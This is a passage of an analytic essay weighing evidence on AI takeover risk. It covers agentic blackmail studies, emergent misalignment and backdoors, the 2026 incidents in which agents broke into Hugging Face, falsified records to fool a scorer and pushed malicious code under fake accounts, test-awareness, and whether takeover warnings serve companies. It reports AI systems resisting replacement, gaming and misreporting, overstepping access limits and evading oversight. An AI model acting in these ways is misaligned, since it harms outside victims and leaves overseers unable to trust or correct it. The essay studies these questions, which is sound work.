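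These explanations predict different behaviour. If a model has made a mistake, better information should change what it does, and its mistakes shouldn't all favour the same conclusion. If it is playing a part, its behaviour should depend on dramatic cues in the prompt and stop when they are removed. If training has given it a goal that nobody intended, it should try another way when one fails, carry on despite evidence that people would object, and behave better when it expects to be watched. Such a goal might still last only as long as the task. To show a lasting drive for power, researchers would have to find models pursuing the same aim across unrelated tasks, even when doing so harms their assigned work.

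### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a made-up firm, along with a harmless business goal. Each model learned from the emails that the firm would replace it that afternoon and that the executive behind the decision was having an affair. Nobody suggested that the model use this information. In one version, where the firm's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

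When Lynch and colleagues removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals from the scenario, the blackmail stopped. Many models still used blackmail when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. Telling the models not to behave this way made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

The blackmail is hard to call a mistake, because the models often wrote that it was unethical before going ahead. It is more plausible that they were playing a part. Like the plot of a thriller, the emails contain a threat, a secret and a deadline, and they leave few options other than blackmail. The researchers admitted that putting so many important facts side by side might have pushed the models towards using them all.

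One of their results counts against the simplest version of that explanation. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent when it concluded that it was being tested. If it had been treating the emails as fiction, it should have used blackmail more often when it thought it was in a test. This is only a correlation, since the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. The study is modest evidence that models will harm someone for the sake of a goal or to stay in operation. It doesn't show how often that would happen in ordinary use, where Anthropic knew of no such case at the time.

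### What insecure code taught a model

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of humanity. Afterwards the model sometimes gave dangerous advice, praised tyrants or declared that AI should enslave people. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions.

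In a control experiment, the researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a security class. The model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause misalignment. The misalignment seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the kind of assistant that would write them.

Neither side seems to have predicted this. Pinker supposes that engineers choose a machine's goals the way they choose what a dishwasher does. On that view, training on bad code should produce only bad code. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with sweeteners suggests an alien, unrecognisable preference, but the model sounded like a film villain. The result most resembles role-play, except that nobody had asked for the role and the model carried it into conversations unrelated to code.

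The result is therefore good evidence for the alignment problem but poor evidence for a takeover. The misaligned behavior appeared in a minority of answers, and a system secretly planning to enslave humanity would be unlikely to reveal its plan. OpenAI researchers later found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples removed most of the effect. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a trigger, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

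### A warning from the study of apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They find that researchers in both fields attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdote and description, and have no strong theory of what they are looking for.

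Research on ape language is a good warning against reading too much into behavior. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some people took it as a new compound word, though she may only have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace set out to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but after studying the videotapes he concluded that Nim had mostly been responding to the teachers' prompts, often by repeating their signs. Language models are even better mimics, and their training data includes many stories about AI systems that turn on their makers.

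The two experiments above are less open to the charge of relying on anecdote than the screenshots that made them famous, because both counted outcomes over many runs and had control conditions. The charge of weak theory is harder to dismiss. Lynch and colleagues showed that a threat of replacement can lead to blackmail, but we would expect that result whether the model has a goal of surviving or is following a familiar story.

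The critique can be tested. If scheming is mostly a matter of how observers interpret a system's behavior, misconduct should become rare or disappear once researchers control for suggestive prompts, and it should seldom appear outside scenarios written to provoke it. In the summer of 2026, several companies and a government institute learned what their agents had been doing on the open internet.

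### Twelve hundred agents and one scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. An agent passed a task by using a particular flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they did both. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then compromised Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

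Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest outside account. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

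The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. They broke into Hugging Face only to learn more about an automatic scorer, which they believed would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check whether they had used that flaw, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Impossible tasks made things worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

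Readers of Omohundro would have expected much of this. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with records of their actions, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of those records. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was wrong and outside their task, yet over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in.

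Someone who expected clumsy, preventable failures would recognise the incident too. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. One had paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and it resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely, and that its existing monitoring would have raised the alarm over a day before the breach. It hadn't applied either to these tests. (Kapoor and Narayanan treat the episode as a failure of control for much the same reason.)

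Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, which is harder to explain because an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were meant to work together. If so, a useful habit carried over into a setting where nobody wanted it, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Since copies of the same model acted differently, it is risky to say that the model has a single goal.

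The investigation also has weaknesses of the kind Summerfield and colleagues worry about. The three investigators had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of what any one agent was thinking.

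### One cockroach or many?

Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, likens the summer's reports to cockroaches because anyone who sees one should assume there are more. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported four cases in which its agents got into other organisations' systems, and Meta reported one. Futrelle also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, who wrote that compared with earlier hacks, the Hugging Face attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

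Anthropic's search for further cases weakly supports the comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but missed a batch that contained a fourth. A second scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Most of the agents in those transcripts had no chance to break into anything, so the figures don't give a rate. The search also relied on a Claude model for the detailed reading. Still, if large attacks had been common, a search that wide should have found more of them.

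Cotra's "50%" is a feeling about how much the agents' scale, cooperation and ambition had grown in six months. That growth is a fair thing to worry about, but nobody knows how much further agents would have to go to take over, and the abilities they still lack include keeping control once people have noticed.

### The UK test and its replay

The other major incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and employs *Lessons from a Chimp*'s first author. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI tested seven models on attacking simulated networks, in 122 runs overall. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting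 incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went outside the scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent.

In the most serious case, after failing to solve the exercise by permitted means, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The attempt failed because another developer spotted the code. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some safeguards off for the test. It knows of no harm from the incident.

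How to interpret the incident depends on whether the model thought the maintainer was a real person or part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI still could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. In recorded reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model concluded that the website it was using was "genuinely real", but it apparently still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

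In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the record just before the malicious submission and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model carry on or asked it directly whether the attack was within the rules.

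After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked when it carried on with the task, and with all 16 edits it did so in every run. Only a direct order not to attack made much difference, and even when the researchers added one, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people.

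This is evidence against the view that the attack was a simple mistake, because better information should have stopped a mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the model made about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. A milder explanation is that models tend to assume they are in a simulation because they spend much of their training in simulations. That might explain the model's wrong answers about whether the maintainer was real, but it doesn't explain the attacks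 that went ahead when the model could answer correctly.

The replay is also some evidence against the idea that the model was scheming, because a system hiding its intentions would not admit, as soon as somebody asked, that its next step would hurt a real person. The model seems instead to have learned one habit for answering questions about right and wrong and another for finishing hard tasks, and training never connected them. This fits Archer and Suhendra's idea of a "plot extender", which continues a story without stepping back from it, fairly well. It is still a concern, because such a model will give an employer excellent answers about its principles even if it doesn't apply them during a hard task.

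### When a model recognises a test

Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the replay, produced no attacks. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 wrote more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and that models that write this usually don't attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

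Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose that two models have exactly the same tendencies and differ only in how often they suspect a test:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it suspects a test | 10% | 90% |
| Attack rate when it suspects one | 2% | 2% |
| Attack rate when it doesn't | 40% | 40% |
| Overall attack rate | 36.2% | 5.8% |

The newer model looks six times safer in tests, but it would be just as dangerous as the older one in real use if nothing made it suspect a test. Researchers can limit the comparison to runs in which a model shows no suspicion, but there are fewer of these as suspicion becomes more common, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

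Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. Opus 4 used blackmail less often when it concluded that it was in a test, while Mythos 5 called its targets simulated and attacked them. The difference may lie in what the model thinks the test is for, since a test of good behaviour gives it a reason to behave well and a hacking exercise gives it a reason to hack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing is real, partly because some models write the same thing in ordinary use. That seems right, because a model that can talk itself into believing that real people are simulated is dangerous whether or not it is sincere.

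The better behaviour of newer models does not currently favour either side. It could be because more capable systems are better at telling when someone is watching, as people worried about a takeover predict, or because companies fix what embarrasses them, as sceptics predict, or both.

### Steady aims or a hot mess

A takeover would require many actions that all serve the same end. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues ask whether the failures of more capable models look like that, or whether the models simply become erratic. They run a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, as it would if the model were steadily pursuing the wrong thing. Variance is the part that changes. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

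incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became, on every task and with every leading model they measured. The effect of model size varied by experiment, though in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They conclude that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This result favours the sceptics, because someone reasoning from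 Bostrom's perfectly consistent agent would expect the reverse.

The finding that incoherence can rise with model size supports the case against takeover fears less than it seems to, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. If a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 9, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent even though the large model has less of both. The risk of a takeover depends on how strong the bias, the consistent part of the error, is and how much an agent can accomplish with it. Most of the tasks were also exam questions, programming problems and the like, where a model has little to gain by misbehaving.

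The Hugging Face incident shows why erratic agents can still produce organised behaviour as a group. Averaging 16 independent attempts cuts the variance to a sixteenth but leaves the bias unchanged. The message board had a similar effect, since agents could drop what had failed and build on what had worked. Individual agents lost track of their scruples and broke each other's tools, but hundreds of them worked in the same direction because they all aimed for a passing score. Pooling also spread a false belief about the scorer through the whole group, and nobody corrected it.

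### An assigned task is not a drive for power

Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hinders understanding. Moody still takes the incidents seriously, and describes at length how agents impersonated real and invented people. The objection is sound, because "rogue" suggests a servant who has turned against a master, whereas the Hugging Face agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them, and Mythos 5 was still trying to solve its exercise. Anthropic found the same thing in its own four cases, where it describes a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

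The alignment problem predicts such conduct. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models found flaws and used a passing score as the proxy. During a training run that fed into the main model, elaborate kinds of cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced them. As OpenAI points out, the boat in CoastRunners went wrong in the same way, though it couldn't act outside its game. We can see that the agents competently pursued something their makers didn't intend without settling what they "really" wanted.

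An agent with a lasting desire for power for its own sake would have had little reason to take such risks over one exam, and good reason to keep quiet until it had more to gain. These agents left their reasoning where people could read it. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever the agents discussed falsifying records, the purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July. By then, many of the runs had ended and the break-in had revealed nothing useful about the scorer.

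Some details fit this picture less well. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster, and the outside investigators didn't examine that week. Some agents also collected access for the group with no particular task in view, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. But that access served a goal the test had given them, and it would take another experiment to find out whether they would have kept collecting access after every agent was given a passing score.

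The distinction is reassuring only while tasks are short. Omohundro's chess robot has no love of power either; its only goal is to keep playing chess. An agent whose job is to pass one exam loses its reason to misbehave when the exam ends. One whose job is to keep a company profitable for ten years would have a reason to hold on to money, access and its own place in the firm for that whole time, and an observer would find it hard to distinguish this from ambition.

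## Whether the takeover story serves AI companies or hides present harms

On 8 September 2026, a few weeks after AI companies disclosed that summer's break-ins, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a thread on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," though he didn't call their safety work fake. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he objected that researchers who see the danger carry on anyway because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop.

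The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to "pace" their progress together.

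President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, and his allies in the technology industry attacked the people voicing them. Other critics suspected the industry itself of spreading the fear. Some said that talk of extinction sells AI products, and some that it invites rules only large companies can afford to follow. Critics also complained that such talk draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, which could be true even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere.

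### Fear as an advertisement

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball explains that alarm could work as "a kind of salesmanship" because a technology that might wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. He nonetheless accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so the timing gave people a reason for suspicion. Coxon had expected the accusation. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

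Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a subtler version of the charge that doesn't depend on deception. He argues that technology companies have long cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. If so, showing that the executives are sincere doesn't refute his argument.

Evidence that fear attracts investment is hard to find. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction also grew. They think ChatGPT explains both, because it excited investors and worried researchers. That is the simpler explanation for the boom as a whole, though a particular company may have gained by sounding frightened.

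Scott Alexander, who campaigns on AI risk, gives the fullest reply to the charge that the takeover story is marketing for AI companies. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. It cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the example of Yoshua Bengio. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the one who says he isn't worried, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company. Others have risked their own money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

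Alexander also points out that company leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would decline, and hoped that companies could learn to cooperate. He was making much the same proposal in September 2026.

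This record refutes the idea that Amodei invented the fear to sell chatbots, but the fear may still have had commercial uses since. Investors and recruits may have favoured founders who talked about enormous stakes, and a company can market a sincere belief as easily as an insincere one. Alexander calls all the corporate-plot stories "clearly false", which is too strong for a version like Ball's. His example of Geoffrey Hinton is also weaker than he suggests, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and so belongs with the people who left a company to speak out, not with those who never had a stake in one.

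Alexander adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues argue that a company that frightens the public is likely to bring regulation on itself, which is why tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. Events in the weeks after Coxon's resignation support this argument. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would be unwelcome news for a company planning a share sale.

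### Rules that only large companies can afford

Alex Kantrowitz thinks the purpose of the takeover story is to bring about regulation. In an interview reprinted by Freethink, he argued that companies like Facebook and Google will endorse rules because they have compliance departments and will have helped draft the rules, while smaller companies will struggle to comply. Simple arithmetic supports his argument. If following a rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends half.

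Some evidence suggests that large AI companies have wanted rules of this kind. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. But a month later *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials to weaken their proposed AI Act, in particular by keeping general-purpose systems like its own out of the "high-risk" category.

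A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, tested the charge more directly. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted almost every small company. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Swoboda and colleagues report that he worried about the burden on the state's AI companies and objected that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models.

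Large companies would naturally oppose a rule aimed only at them, so their opposition doesn't show that they would also oppose one that hurt their rivals. But the bill shows that fear of catastrophe can lead to rules that burden the biggest companies and exempt small ones. Whether a safety law protects large companies depends on its thresholds and costs, which anyone can check in its text.

Lobbying disclosures are weak evidence of whether the takeover story serves AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both warn of extinction, increased their reported federal lobbying spending between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI from $260,000 to $1.76 million and Anthropic from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, LeCun, dismissed fears of extinction, spent about $24 million in 2024, nearly ten times as much as the other two together. These totals suggest that all three companies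 wanted influence, but much of Meta's lobbying had nothing to do with AI, and companies have to disclose which bills and issues they lobbied on but not which side they took.

### The campaign against the warnings

The people who dismiss the warnings have backers too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026), founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, examined the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading them. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism (a movement that funds much AI safety work) a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine existed before September, and each spiked right after the resignation.

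Many of the accounts belonged to people with a stake in the outcome. Johnston names the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, and two industry-affiliated political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He also found active accounts with no known industry ties, including a few on the left that dismissed the safety fears as industry hype.

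Johnston's evidence is better at showing who was loudest than at showing that they coordinated. We would expect a spike after a big news story whether people were reacting independently or taking part in an organised campaign. He also searched for accounts that attacked AI safety and did not map the other side in the same way, though he acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk.

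The AI industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation, so it has no single position for the takeover story to serve. Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

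### When a motive matters

Nobody can refute the takeover argument by showing that Anthropic profits from it, or defend it by showing that Andreessen Horowitz profits from denying it. The argument depends on whether training produces unintended goals, whether those goals would favour seizing power and whether people could correct the system in time, and anyone can examine those questions.

A speaker's motives matter when listeners can't check the claim, and outsiders can't see how capable a company's unreleased models are or what its executives say in private. Suppose a company that benefits from alarm would call its unreleased model dangerous 90 percent of the time if it was dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't. A listener who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the model was dangerous should raise that estimate only to 60 percent after the company's announcement. Suppose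 instead that the warning came from an employee who would lose money by speaking out, and who would speak out 30 percent of the time if the model was dangerous and 3 percent of the time if it wasn't. The same listener, starting from 50 percent, should then raise the estimate to about 91 percent.

The calculation assumes the employee is in a position to know. Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right about extinction. Ball complains that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could wipe people out, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which everybody had already read about. Nobody seemed curious how Hubinger arrived at his 10 percent either. These are fair complaints. People inside a company may know a lot about its models and safety culture without knowing much more than anyone else about whether a machine could defeat humanity.

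Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word is better still. The outside investigators' counts from the Hugging Face attack deserve more trust than a press release by OpenAI or a thread by one of its critics.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

The complaint about distraction predates the 2026 quarrel. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop the complaint in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, arguing that those who promise an AI utopia and those who predict an AI apocalypse both exaggerate what the technology can do, which benefits the companies selling it.

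Critics point to present harms, including surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Ball adds fraud, sexual images of children and deepfakes that undermine elections. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) says the American military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets for an air strike in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing over 100 children. He also cites the claim that the insurer UnitedHealth used a model with a very high error rate to refuse treatment. Grossman grants that existential risk deserves some attention, but he argues that many current harms come from people overrating AI, and that apocalyptic fantasies are useful to anyone who opposes ordinary AI regulation.

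His examples suggest one way the takeover story could do damage. Officers and managers who constantly hear that AI is close to superhuman may trust it with decisions it makes badly. Nobody has measured how much the story contributes to this, and ordinary advertising, which promotes AI's abilities without calling it dangerous, seems at least as likely a cause.

Ball also argues that describing machines as rebellious can hide a company's carelessness. Much of the press wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", and the investigators' report described agents as "recruiters" and "coordinators". Ball quotes Melanie Mitchell, who says that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and mistakenly left the model a route to the internet. This is a good reason to write more carefully about such incidents, but not to stop discussing takeover, since Coxon's own thread blamed the companies rather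 than the machines.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, each participant saw five with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely the outcomes were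 and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms didn't fall consistently, and participants in every group of the third study thought these harms were more likely than existential ones. The result that best fits the distraction theory came from the second study, where the existential headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). In the larger third study, these ratings rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

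So five headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or jobs. But participants gave their ratings soon after a single exposure, and months of alarming coverage might have a different effect. The rating scales also let people report more concern about one danger without reporting less about another, whereas legislatures and newspapers have limited time and space and may have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

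A poll from the week of Coxon's resignation, when extinction was all over the news, fits the experiments. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that 64 percent of about 2,300 respondents thought advanced AI would likely threaten humanity's survival eventually, while 80 percent expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. The pollster, Blue Rose Research, is aligned with the Democrats, and a think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

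The best evidence about institutions is what governments have done. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the same period that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding as talk of extinction grew. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the laws themselves.

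These examples show that lawmakers can attend to both kinds of danger, but they might still have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, may do little to prevent a takeover, so the two goals compete for a limited budget. Other measures serve both. A law requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents would help the victims of today's incidents and people watching for signs of more serious danger.

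### Can stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Language models learn from text that includes decades of stories about machines turning on their makers and much writing about the takeover argument. If a model learns from this material how an AI is supposed to behave, people who warn about hostile AI might be helping to create it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. Two had the same text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved either badly or well. For the fourth, the researchers filtered out most text about AI. They then gave each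 model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not the others:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
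| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, and only in the situations they described, while the stories of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new situations. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training as assistants, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model trained on clear examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

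This is much stronger evidence that good examples help than that frightening ones do harm. Removing text about AI did reduce misaligned choices, but the filter took out about 9 percent of the main training text, including neutral discussion, so the drop can't be attributed to removing doom stories alone. The models were also far less capable than commercial ones, and choosing between two written answers is very different from running a company's email.

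Anthropic has investigated the same question in its commercial models, starting from the blackmail experiments. In a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company described "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source of the behaviour. Its technical report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), puts more of the responsibility on Anthropic, concluding that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI behaves, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly playing a different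 character.

Further training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. That shows how much such documents can help, but it doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because training can reduce a behavior without addressing its original cause. A company also has an obvious reason to blame the internet.

Later training can undo what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about an invented charter that tells shipping clerks to allocate work fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter also made the most profit. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated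 the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked. Baines and colleagues also cite a follow-up to Tice's work, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems.

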